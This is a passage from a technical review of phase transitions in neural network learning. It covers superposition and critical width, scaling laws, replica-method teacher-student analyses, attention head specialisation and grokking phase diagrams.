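The critical width depends only weakly on the total number of features. In this table, having a hundred times as many features at most doubles the critical width, whereas doubling the number active at once nearly doubles it.

The boundary lies at twice the width at which representing a feature increases the loss as much as dropping it, because each additional feature also adds noise to all the others.

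The figure of 265 is rough. Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks at these settings as fully representing from width 350 upwards. The derivation assumes that the noise is small compared with the feature values, but at width 265 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the average value of an active feature. The constant factor is also unreliable, because it implies that the critical width rises when feature values vary more, while in the trained networks it falls. Minimising the loss numerically, without the last few simplifications, gives the right trend. The dependence on Ē is better supported, because the transitions for different Ē line up when Guo and colleagues divide the widths by Ē ln(*n*/Ē).

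### The loss on each side

Far below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features. It is about 4Ē/(3*n*), proportional to the number of active features, and depends only weakly on width. Far above it, every feature is represented and the loss is

L ≈ (2/3)(Ē²/(*nm*)) ln(*n*/Ē),

so doubling the width halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features raises it almost fourfold. In the simplified formula the two branches meet at *m*\* with the same slope, and only the curvature changes, so there is no kink like the one in the two-feature example.

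At the critical width, the network represents every feature, but the formula still gives each one half the error it would have if the network dropped it. Cutting that fraction from half to a tenth requires five times the critical width, or about 1,300 dimensions in the example.

### Unequal and correlated features

Guo and colleagues then made some features more common than others, with the *i*-th most common feature active with a probability proportional to 1/*i*ᶻ, so that a larger *z* gives a steeper decline. As the layer gets wider, the network represents common features first and rare ones last, so the critical width increases with *z*. The loss nevertheless decreases as *z* increases, because common features receive a larger share of the dimensions and have less noise. The approximation does not predict this decrease because it treats all represented features alike. A correction for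 small differences in frequency does predict a decrease, but it overestimates how strongly the representation adapts.

The boundary disappears if the frequencies are too unequal. At *z* = 2 the lengths change gradually from common to rare features even in narrow layers, so the features no longer form two groups. The transition is well defined only up to about *z* = 1. Word frequencies in natural language have an exponent close to 1, so language lies near the edge of the range where this phase diagram applies.

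Correlations can also move the boundary. If the number of active features varies more from input to input while its average stays the same, the critical width goes up. It can't keep rising, because features that are only ever active together, with fixed values, need only one direction between them.

### The link to compressed sensing

The expression Ē ln(*n*/Ē) also appears in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If at most *k* of the *n* numbers are non-zero, a constant multiple of *k* log(*n*/*k*) random measurements is enough.

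The width scales the same way in both formulas, but the two results establish different things. As Shi and colleagues explain, the compressed-sensing guarantee covers exact recovery of every such list, by a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input. A single linear map that must work on every input needs a width that grows almost as *k*². The toy model has only a linear map and a ReLU, and its readout is still poor at the critical width. Guo and colleagues suggest that the width below which one thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions is also the width below which full representation stops being worthwhile.

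The boundary may also appear outside the toy model. Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka (2026) trained narrow networks to imitate a language model, and the loss of networks narrower than a critical width of the same form stopped improving at a floor.

### Weight decay as a control

In these experiments, the data and the width determine how many features the network represents. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) had earlier shown, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, that weight decay can control this number separately. They trained nearly the same model with different amounts of weight decay, including negative amounts, which pull the length of each direction towards 1. With strong positive decay, the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions, or fewer (they call this weak superposition). It represents nearly all the features when the decay is negative (strong superposition).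 This worked for every frequency distribution they tried.

The loss depends on width differently in the two regimes. In weak superposition, the loss is about 4/3 times the total frequency of the features the network drops. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*ᶻ with *z* above 1 and the network keeps the *m* most common features, the loss falls as 1/*m*ᶻ⁻¹. At *z* = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 per cent. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

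In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps, whose squares shrink as 1/*m*, and the shape of the frequency distribution matters much less. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to a power of 1/*m*, using 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline.

The exception is a steep power law, with *z* above about 1.5, for which the exponent rises to roughly 2(*z* − 1). Their explanation is that only about *m*²/2 directions can keep their overlaps small, so rarer features crowd together and the loss depends on how common those features are. They call the rule an observation because they did not solve the model.

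The two studies agree that loss scales as 1/*m* but differ on how it depends on Ē, the number of active features. Liu and colleagues measured a loss roughly proportional to Ē, while Guo and colleagues found nearly quadratic growth. The two results may apply under different conditions, because Liu and colleagues used unequal frequencies and tested only up to about seven active features per input, whereas the quadratic law is for many active features.

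### The same law in language models

Liu and colleagues then compared the 1/*m* law with four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the language-model head as the feature's direction. The head is the network's last matrix, which turns the hidden activations into a score for every possible next token. The vocabularies have more than fifty thousand tokens and the layers at most a few thousand dimensions, yet no row has length zero, so by this measure the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows also falls roughly as 1/*m*, though the data are noisy enough that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

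For the loss, they fitted

L = C/*m*ᵃ + a constant

to results on four text collections. C and the exponent *a* were the same for all models, and each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection had its own constant. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling.

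These exponents are close to the predicted 1, although 0.91 is a little more than two standard errors below it. Shi and colleagues judge that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the language-model head but do not identify what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole. Tokens are a convenient choice of feature, but a language model also represents grammar, topics and facts, and it would do so in intermediate layers, which the analysis did not measure. The toy-model argument assumes that directions spread out evenly, so it proves nothing about a trained language model.

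The argument depends heavily on treating tokens as the features. Token frequencies have *z* close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would fall very slowly with width, which is not what happens. But if the relevant features were something else, with frequencies falling at *z* = 1.91, weak superposition would also give an exponent of 0.91, so the fit alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues also don't know why language models would be in strong superposition, since developers don't train them with negative weight decay. They suggest that the loss function used for predicting tokens may favour it.

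Depth is a further complication. Within a model family, wider models usually have more layers too, so a fit against width alone also picks up the effect of depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two by fitting

L = c₁/*m* + c₂/ℓ + a constant,

where ℓ is the number of layers, after removing the part of the loss due to unfinished training. For Pythia they had only six sufficiently large models from which to estimate three numbers, and they call the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time. The Chinchilla models cover more combinations of width and depth and agree better with the formula. Both fits set the exponents to 1 in advance, so they show that the data are compatible with a 1/*m* law without measuring the exponent afresh.

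Liu and Gore acknowledge that such scaling laws are still more commonly explained by power laws in the data. In that explanation, a network learns frequent features or skills first, and larger networks also learn rarer ones. The exponent then depends on the data, whereas strong superposition keeps it near 1 over a wide range of frequency distributions. Training language models that differ only in width on data with deliberately altered feature frequencies could distinguish the two explanations. Shi and colleagues also call for tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

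## How does statistical physics calculate where the boundaries lie?

Guo and colleagues' toy networks always had enough data. Real training sets are finite, so a network may see too few examples to represent a feature even when it has room for it. For about four decades, physicists have been calculating how many examples are enough. Their method gives the position and type of a boundary without training any networks, but it works only for artificial problems whose correct answer is known.

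### A teacher and a student

In the artificial problem, a teacher network with fixed random weights labels random inputs. A student network trains on the labelled examples without access to the teacher's weights. The researcher knows these weights, so they can check whether the student has found the teacher's features or only imitates some of its outputs.

In the simplest case, both networks consist of one linear unit. An input x is a list of *d* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the teacher outputs w\*·x/√d, and the student outputs w·x/√d. Two overlaps summarise the student:

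R = w·w\*/d and Q = w·w/d.

R measures the student's alignment with the teacher, and Q measures the size of the student's weights. If the teacher's weights satisfy w\*·w\*/d = 1, the average squared difference between the two outputs on a new input is

‖w − w\*‖²/d = 1 − 2R + Q.

The test error of a student with a million weights therefore depends on only two numbers, R and Q. This is also true of a nonlinear unit. For random inputs, the weighted sums inside the teacher and the student follow a joint normal distribution that R and Q determine completely, so the average of any function of these sums depends only on R and Q. The overlaps serve as order parameters, and networks with several hidden units have one overlap for each pair of units.

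The boundaries depend on which examples the student happened to receive, but this randomness disappears when the number of examples N and *d* both grow large while the sample complexity α = N/*d* stays fixed. Each example gives one equation for the unknown weights, so for a network whose number of weights grows as *d*², α is defined as N/*d*².

### The replica method

To find the typical overlaps of a trained student at a given α, the first step is to replace the search for the best weights with a probability distribution. Each weight setting w receives the probability e^(−βL(w))/Z, where L is the training loss and Z is the sum of e^(−βL(w)) over all weight settings. Physicists call β the inverse temperature. When β is small, good and bad settings are almost equally likely, and as β goes to infinity only the settings with the lowest loss remain. The free energy is −(log Z)/β. Calculating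 it separately for each set of overlap values gives a curve like the one with one or two dips described earlier. A set of overlaps has a low free energy if weights with those overlaps fit the data well, or if there are very many such weights.

Z depends on the random training set, and the typical behaviour follows from the average of log Z over training sets. The logarithm makes this average hard to calculate. It would be easier to average Z first and take the logarithm afterwards, but a few unusual training sets with an enormous Z can dominate that average. The replica identity gets around the problem with powers of Z:

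⟨log Z⟩ = limit of (⟨Zᵏ⟩ − 1)/k as k → 0,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over training sets. Suppose, for example, that log Z has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then ⟨Zᵏ⟩ = exp(kμ + k²σ²/2), and the identity gives the correct average, μ. The logarithm of the average Z would be μ + σ²/2.

If k is a whole number, Zᵏ describes k copies of the student, called replicas, that all train on the same examples. The next step is to average over these examples. Because they are independent, the average over the training set equals the average over a single example, raised to the power N. The result no longer contains the data and depends on the weights only through the overlaps. Averaging also links the replicas. They fit the same examples, so they tend to resemble one another, and the formula contains the overlaps between replicas as well as their overlaps with the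 teacher.

Both the number of weight settings with given overlaps and the effect of the loss change exponentially with *d*. The average therefore takes the form

⟨Zᵏ⟩ ≈ ∫ e^(dΦ),

where the integral runs over the possible values of the overlaps, and Φ depends only on those values, k, α and the training settings. When *d* is large, even a slight advantage in Φ outweighs everything else, just as a large system is almost always in the deeper of two dips. The calculation then needs only the points where the derivatives of Φ are zero. This is the saddle-point method, and it gives one equation for each overlap.

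Taking the number of copies, k, to zero requires a formula that still makes sense when k is not a whole number. Physicists usually get one by assuming replica symmetry, which means that every pair of copies has the same overlap. The formula then contains k as an ordinary variable, and the limit leaves a small set of equations that a computer can solve by iteration.

Parts of this calculation are not rigorous. The identity is exact, but there is no general guarantee that a formula derived for whole numbers of copies remains valid down to zero, or that *d* can go to infinity before k goes to zero. Replica symmetry can also fail. If the good weight settings form many separate clusters, two copies in the same cluster are more alike than two copies in different clusters, so a single overlap cannot describe every pair. Mathematicians have proved replica-symmetric formulas for convex losses, which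 have no separate local minima, and for some non-convex ones. Replica symmetry also holds for a student that knows the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights, and makes the best possible use of the data. Neither guarantee covers the attention model in *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), so the paper assumes replica symmetry and compares the results with trained networks.

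### Competing solutions

The final equations often have several solutions, each describing a different kind of student. In one solution all hidden units may be alike, while in another each unit is aligned with a different feature. The solution with the lowest free energy describes the best weights. The others can describe local minima, where training may get stuck.

Theorists locate a continuous boundary by taking the solution in which all units are alike, adding a tiny amount of alignment and running the equations for one more iteration. This multiplies the alignment by a factor J, which depends on α. Over repeated iterations, the alignment shrinks towards zero if J is below 1, but if J is above 1 it grows until the equations settle at a new solution. The boundary is at J = 1, and just beyond it the new solution differs only slightly from the old one.

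At a first-order boundary, the specialised solution lies some distance from the symmetric one. As α increases, the specialised solution first appears and then becomes better than the symmetric one. The symmetric solution becomes unstable only later, if at all. Until then, a student that starts from random weights can stay in the symmetric solution even though the data are sufficient for a better one.

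### Specialisation in committee machines

A committee machine is a two-layer network that adds up the outputs of its hidden units with equal weights. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the network's output, so they can all remain equivalent. In the unspecialised phase, each student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit and represents only the average of the teacher's features. In the specialised phase, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. Schwarze and Hertz showed in *Generalization in a large committee machine* (1992) and a sequel a year later that adding examples can move a network from the unspecialised phase to the specialised one. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues proved the replica formula for a student that makes optimal use of the data in *The committee machine* (2018).

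Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, solved the version with ReLU units. It has many hidden units, K, but far fewer than input dimensions, and α is the number of examples per weight, N/(Kd). The order parameter is Δ = R − S, where R is the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit and S is its overlap with any other teacher unit. In the unspecialised phase Δ is 0, and the error stays at 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, however many examples the student receives. For small Δ, the free energy has the standard form for a continuous transition,

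f = constant + c₂Δ² + c₄Δ⁴, with c₄ > 0,

and c₂ changes sign at

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

The boundary is at 6.9 examples per weight when β = 1 and at 1.2 when β = 10, and it approaches 0.57 as β goes to infinity. Beyond the boundary, Δ grows as the square root of α − α_c. The error depends on Δ², so it falls linearly from its plateau, with a kink at α_c.

With sigmoidal units, whose S-shaped response levels off at both ends, the specialisation transition is first-order instead. Whether specialisation begins gradually or with a jump therefore depends on the activation function, as it partly did for features in the compression models. Afanah and Rosenow assumed replica symmetry without testing whether it is stable, so the value of 0.57 depends on that assumption.

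### Wider and deeper networks

Committee machines are narrow compared with their inputs. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to networks whose hidden layers grow in proportion to the input. These networks have on the order of *d*² weights, so here α = N/d². The student knows the teacher's architecture and averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighted by their probability given the data. No other method can achieve a lower average squared error from the same examples, so the results are limits set by the data.

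With one hidden layer, there are two main phases, and counting coefficients helps explain them. The teacher's output is the sum of a part linear in the input, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has *d* coefficients, the quadratic part about *d*²/2 and the cubic part about *d*³/6. From a number of examples proportional to *d*², a student can learn the linear part perfectly and the quadratic part approximately without finding any of the teacher's hidden units. That is too few examples to learn the cubic coefficients one by one, so to learn them the student has to recover the teacher's weights, which number only about *d*² and determine all the coefficients.

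Below a critical α, the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error doesn't depend on how the teacher's hidden weights are distributed. Individual student units align with individual teacher units above the critical α, in the specialisation phase. Tanh, a common S-shaped activation function, has no quadratic part, so a tanh network's error is flat throughout the universal phase and drops suddenly at the boundary. ReLU does have a quadratic part, so a ReLU network's error starts to fall before the boundary.

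The order in which units specialise depends on their readout weights, which set how much each unit contributes to the output. Barbier and colleagues tested a teacher with readout weights of ±1/√5 and ±3/√5 in equal numbers. The units with weights of ±3/√5 specialise first. The others specialise at a second transition, near α = 5 in the tanh example, and this lowers the error only a little. If all readout weights are equal, the units specialise together, and if the weights vary continuously, there is an endless series of small transitions. Readout weight thus acts much like importance in the toy model of superposition, except that weak features are missing here for lack of data rather than lack of space.

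With two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second when the readouts vary continuously. This order follows from the equations, because the second layer's overlap affects the output only in combination with the first layer's. If the first layer's overlap is zero, the examples contain no usable information about the second layer's individual weights. The student can still learn something about the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either one. When all readouts are equal, the second layer and the product emerge together in an abrupt transition.

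For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues solved only the case where the activation function has no linear or quadratic part, which excludes the standard ones. In that case, all layers begin to specialise at the same α, but deeper layers align less closely with the teacher. The number of examples needed per layer also rises with depth.

Barbier and colleagues believe that their formulas are exact for some activation functions, and they have a partial proof for networks with one hidden layer whose activation function has no quadratic part. They are less sure about activation functions with a quadratic part. A purely quadratic network should never specialise, because its symmetry makes it impossible to recover a teacher's normally distributed weights. Yet the equations appear to give a specialised solution when the hidden layer is narrower than roughly the input dimension. The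 resulting free energy differs from the correct one by at most about 1 per cent, and the discrepancy may be a numerical error, but this case shows that good agreement with experiments is not enough to establish that a formula is exact.

### What the data permit and what algorithms find

A student that makes optimal use of the data may need an impossible amount of computation. Aubin and colleagues found conditions in which a committee machine has enough data to reach a low error, but the best efficient algorithm they tested doesn't reach it. Barbier and colleagues looked for such gaps using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings at random according to their probability given the data, and Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent.

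When Monte Carlo starts at the teacher's weights, which requires already knowing the answer, it stays in the specialised solution and has the predicted error. From random weights, in networks with one hidden layer, both algorithms quickly reach a plateau that matches the universal solution and stay there. The universal solution acts as the old dip in a first-order transition. The number of steps needed to leave the plateau appears to grow exponentially with *d* for teachers whose readouts are equal or take only a few different values, but the tests were inconclusive for normally distributed readouts.

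In ReLU networks, Adam plateaus at twice the error of the universal solution, as expected for a single weight setting drawn from that solution. Averaging the predictions of *s* such settings should reduce the factor from 2 to (*s* + 1)/*s*. When Barbier and colleagues gave the student 500 hidden units and the teacher had 100, Adam reached about 1.2 times the error of the universal solution, the value predicted for an average of five settings. The extra width therefore brought the student closer to the universal solution, but the student still did not specialise.

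In networks with two hidden layers, Monte Carlo got stuck in a better state, in which only the first layer had specialised. This state is a separate solution of the equations. In the cases tested, Adam stopped at the universal solution instead, and Barbier and colleagues don't know why.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculated a threshold for gradient descent itself. Their teacher's output depends on a small, fixed number of directions in the input, and only the student's first layer is trainable. Gradient descent learns some of these directions within a few steps. Others are hard to learn because the labels carry no information about their sign. For example, if the output is a symmetric function of two features, the student soon learns the sum of their directions, but the difference is hard to learn. The student is then much like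 an unspecialised committee machine, which has learned the average of the features but can't distinguish between them.

The main example is phase retrieval, where the label is the square of w\*·x and the task is to find w\*. Replacing w\* with −w\* leaves every label unchanged, so the direction is hard. An efficient algorithm based on the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data can find a direction correlated with w\* once there is more than half an example per input dimension. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do this with fewer. For gradient descent on a single neuron with a GeLU activation, starting from random weights, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension, about twelve times as many. In experiments with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose near the predicted value. Starting gradient descent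 from the eigenvector method's estimate cut the number of examples needed to about a fifth.

The curvature of the loss determines the threshold. Gradient descent first moves along steep slopes, which in this example contain no information about w\*. Once the slope is small, further progress depends on directions in which the loss curves downward. These are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, that have negative eigenvalues. Above the threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector points partly towards w\*. Just above the threshold the separation is small, so gradient descent leaves the flat region slowly, and the test error may fall long after the training error, as in grokking.

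Montanari and Wang proved that this change in the Hessian occurs after a fixed number of steps. The claim that gradient descent then follows the new direction, which takes a time that grows with the logarithm of *d*, rests on a heuristic argument and simulations. The factor of twelve between the thresholds is specific to this example and would change with the activation function, the loss, the width and the starting weights.

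### Attention heads

Researchers have recently applied the same methods to attention. In *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found that the best solution for a single attention layer switches from relating tokens by position to relating them by content once the amount of data passes a critical sample complexity. Lavie and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for the emergence of one copy head, an attention head that copies a token from elsewhere in the text.

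Catteau and colleagues asked when several heads take on different functions. In their task, a sequence contains L tokens, each a list of *d* random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. Each head scores every token by its inner product with the head's weight vector. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these to average the tokens. The model outputs the mean over its heads. Training minimises the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the weight vectors, so λ sets the strength of weight decay.

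In the first version of the task there are two heads, and the signal is made of two features. One has the same sign in every sequence, while the other flips its sign at random. Two identical heads can find the relevant token by looking for the constant feature. To use the flipping feature, the heads must divide the work, so that one looks for the constant feature plus the flipping one and the other for the constant feature minus the flipping one. Depending on α and λ, the best solution is in one of three phases:

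| Phase | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Weight vectors of the two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation-symmetric | Positive, equal for both heads | Zero | Identical |
| Permutation-symmetry-broken | Positive, equal for both heads | Zero | Different |
| Specialised | Positive, equal for both heads | Opposite signs | Different |

In the symmetry-broken phase, the heads differ only in directions unrelated to either feature, because they have fitted chance patterns in the training set. A researcher who saw their different attention patterns could easily conclude that the heads had specialised, although neither had learned anything about the flipping feature.

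With enough weight decay, the symmetry-broken phase is absent. The heads are identical at small α and specialise at a single continuous transition, where the test error has a kink. When the weight decay λ is below a certain value, the symmetry-broken phase appears between the other two, and specialisation requires a larger α. The boundary of the specialised phase therefore bends back, so at a fixed number of examples, reducing the weight decay can bring a network into the specialised phase and then out of it again.

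Catteau and colleagues checked the diagram by training the model with up to 6,000 dimensions and ten random seeds per setting. The trained networks reached the predicted best solutions without the long plateaus that Barbier and colleagues saw. This fits with a continuous transition, in which no barrier separates the old solution from the new one. The agreement also supports replica symmetry at the settings Catteau and colleagues tested, but they warn that the assumption needs particular scrutiny when weight decay is low.

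In the second version of the task, every feature varies randomly around zero from one sequence to the next, some more strongly than others. The model has two heads for each feature. At small α, it learns none of the features, and its test error at first rises with more data because it fits noise. As α increases, it learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, each at a separate continuous transition. In the main example, the two features have variances of 5 and 4, and the model learns the one with variance 5 first.

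This order is a property of the best solution for each dataset size, so it doesn't depend on the path training takes. Catteau and colleagues describe it as a statistical form of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. They also derive a link between these thresholds and when heads specialise during training.

They then calculated how little data an ideal method would need. In the large-size limit, a feature with variance ν is recoverable only if

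α > 1/ν².

For variances of 5 and 4, the limits are 0.04 and 0.0625 examples per dimension. The attention model needs more than this for each feature, even when training reaches the lowest regularised loss, because that optimum uses the data less efficiently than an ideal method would. The gap in Barbier and colleagues' experiments arose instead because the algorithm failed to find a solution that the model could represent.

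### Real data, depth and optimisers

Most of these calculations assume that the inputs are random noise, apart from any features the researcher has planted in them. Barbier and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. Their prediction for a network with one hidden layer used only the correlations between pixels, and it matched the measured error except at small α, where a few very strong correlations probably caused the difference. The labels still came from a random teacher, so the experiment did not test a realistic task.

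The treatment of depth is also limited. Catteau and colleagues model one attention layer and none of the other parts of a language model. Barbier and colleagues study deeper networks, but these have no attention, and their teacher's layers are random, whereas a language model's layers are trained together. The replica method also describes the best or most probable weights and leaves out the optimiser. Montanari and Wang include gradient descent, but only for a two-layer network with a fixed output layer.

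Catteau and colleagues therefore looked for similar changes in networks that they could not solve. They first trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to convergence on datasets of different sizes. Each dataset consisted of artificial sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions of decreasing importance. With larger datasets, the transformer used more of the groups in its predictions, beginning with the most important, which resembles the cascade in the solvable model.

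For their experiment on real text, Catteau and colleagues trained BERT-Small, a language model that learns to fill in masked words. It has four layers with eight attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia, with five random seeds for each dataset size. Within each run, the sequences and masked positions stayed the same, so repeated passes over the data added no new information. From each run, they took the checkpoint with the lowest error on separate text.

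Some heads in such models link grammatically related words, such as a noun and its article. Catteau and colleagues measured this with 1,000 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the word that each word depends on. They treated the word a head attends to most strongly as its prediction, and scored the model by the fraction of correct predictions from its best single head. With small datasets, the model soon overfitted and the score stayed low. As the dataset grew, the score rose sharply and the validation error fell abruptly over a limited range of sizes. Results also varied more between seeds near the rise, as expected near a continuous transition.

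The result resembles the solvable model, but differs in some details. Catteau and colleagues scored the four most common grammatical relations separately, and all four emerged at about the same dataset size instead of one after another. Grammar may emerge as a whole, or the four relations may be too similar in strength to separate. The position of the rise also depends on the learning rate, because stopping at the best checkpoint selects from the weights a particular run passes through. In the theory, the boundary is a property of the minimum of the loss. Catteau and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with explicit regularisation and training to convergence, to test whether different procedures give the same critical dataset size. They also propose varying the size of the model, because with only one size they can't tell whether the rise would sharpen in larger networks.

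## How do weight decay, learning rate and the amount of data decide whether a network memorises or generalises?

Replica calculations leave out the training algorithm. Researchers who study memorisation use the algorithm's settings as the axes of their phase diagrams, and they usually train networks on modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, the network must output the remainder after dividing their sum by *p*. With *p* = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13.

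There are only 97² = 9,409 such questions, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. A network can answer the training questions by memorising them or by learning the rule, but only learning the rule helps it answer the rest. Researchers at OpenAI first reported grokking on tasks of this kind in 2022.

### Four outcomes on one map

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, introduced a map with four phases. Their networks have two parts. An embedding layer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns these lists into an answer. In most of the maps, the embeddings have a fixed learning rate of 0.001, and the axes are the decoder's learning rate and its weight decay. Each run falls into one of four phases, depending on whether and when its accuracy passes 90 per cent within 100,000 steps:

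| Phase | Fits the training questions | Answers unseen questions | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

A network memorises when its decoder learns fast and has little weight decay, because the decoder can fit the training answers before the embeddings form a useful arrangement. A fast decoder with heavy weight decay leads to confusion. Grokking occurs at settings between those that produce comprehension and those that produce memorisation, so Liu and colleagues regard it as a result of badly chosen settings.

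These maps come from a toy model that learns either ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 or the composition of permutations of three objects. Liu and colleagues also mapped a transformer on addition modulo 53. Unlike in the toy model, some weight decay on the decoder made generalisation much faster. With enough dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared.

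Two of the boundaries depend on the time limits. A network that would generalise after 200,000 steps counts as memorising, and changing the permitted delay to 2,000 steps would move the boundary between comprehension and grokking.

### How much data fixes the representation

The toy model's decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings, E_a + E_b, so we can work out when the training questions force the embeddings into a regular arrangement.

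Suppose a network is learning to add the numbers 0 to 3, and its training set contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which have the same answer. If the decoder gets both right and never gives the same answer for two different inputs, then E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, where Eₙ is the embedding of n, so the embedding of 1 lies halfway between those of 0 and 2. If the training set also contains 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, the embedding of 2 lies halfway between those of 1 and 3. All four embeddings are then evenly spaced on a line, so E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂. A network that has learned 1 + 2 = 3 therefore also answers 0 + 3 correctly, without having seen it. If the training set lacked 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, the embedding of 3 could be anywhere.

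Every pair of training questions with the same answer adds an equation of this kind. With enough equations, the only remaining solutions are evenly spaced ones, E_k = a + kb, for any starting point a and step b. The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 questions, counting *i* + *j* and *j* + *i* as one. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set is likely to force even spacing once it contains more than about 40 per cent of these questions.

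Their order parameter is the fraction of all valid equations that a network's embeddings satisfy. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to raise this fraction above 0.95 changed sharply near the same threshold of 40 per cent. Above the threshold, more data shortened the delay, as the theory predicts, although the predicted times were only roughly right.

The argument assumes an idealised decoder and a network with addition built in. For modular addition, the regular arrangement is a circle, on which *p* − 1 is next to 0. A circle appeared in the two main directions of the transformer's embeddings when the transformer began to generalise perfectly. This fits the theory, but the 40 per cent figure doesn't apply to other tasks and networks.

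### Why weight decay favours the rule

The usual explanation is that a network can fit the training set either by memorising it or by learning the rule, but the rule needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. A network that memorises has to store many separate answers, while a network that has learned the rule can reuse the same few periodic patterns for all of them. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) argues that the sum of the squared weights grows in proportion to *p* when the network memorises, and in proportion to the number of patterns when it learns the rule.

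The move takes time. Let η be the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. If only weight decay acts on the weights, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, so halving them takes about 0.69/(ηλ) steps. For ηλ = 0.0001, that is about 6,900 steps.

This argument doesn't explain how useful features grow after the network has fitted its training set. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, published a more detailed account in September 2026. They consider a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained on the squared error. Weight decay pulls the outputs towards zero, so they always fall slightly short of their targets. For a given pattern in the targets, the missing fraction is

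2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights can move the outputs along that pattern (with λ in the same units). If the network has only weak features for a pattern, Λ is small and the missing fraction is large. It is 67 per cent for Λ = λ and 2 per cent for Λ = 98λ. The training accuracy can still be 100 per cent, because the correct answer only needs to have the highest output.

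The remaining error keeps changing the weights. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting the outputs along a pattern also strengthens the features for it. Then Λ changes at the rate

2λ[*ay*/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ],

where *y* is the size of the pattern in the targets and *a* is the strength of the feedback. The first term is growth driven by the remaining error, and the second is shrinkage due to weight decay. Since λ multiplies the whole expression, the growth takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). Λ rises smoothly, but many unseen questions need a similar value of Λ before the correct answer has the highest output, so the accuracy on them can rise suddenly.

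### The inverse relation between learning rate and weight decay

If training stops after T steps, a network generalises only if ηλT is large enough. The boundary of the memorisation region should therefore follow

η = constant/(λT).

Pracher and colleagues trained 1,890 small transformers on addition modulo 23 for 60,000 steps each, using 42 learning rates (η) and 45 strengths of weight decay (λ). Over a thirtyfold range of weight decay, the boundary between memorising and generalising was close to η = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵/λ, so a network with a tenth of the weight decay needed ten times the learning rate to generalise. On this line, ηλT is about 1, where T is the number of training steps. In a grid of 7,560 two-layer networks, the boundary was slightly steeper, with η falling roughly as λ^−1.17.

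If the theory is right, training ten times longer would lower the line by a factor of ten. Networks in this part of the memorisation region stopped training before they could generalise, so its edge is a different kind of boundary from those in the earlier sections, which separate one best solution from another.

More training can't make up for weight decay (λ) that is too strong. Above a certain λ, the features stop growing before they are strong enough for the network to answer unseen questions. At a slightly higher λ, the network can't even fit the training set. Pracher and colleagues put these limits at about 0.0007 and 0.0008 for the two-layer networks. Training also becomes unstable at very high learning rates.

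The grids all used a single random seed. Pracher and colleagues call a network "grokking" if it ends above 90 per cent on both sets of questions, however short the delay. They fitted the constants in their boundary curve to the map itself, so the fit tests only the curve's shape.

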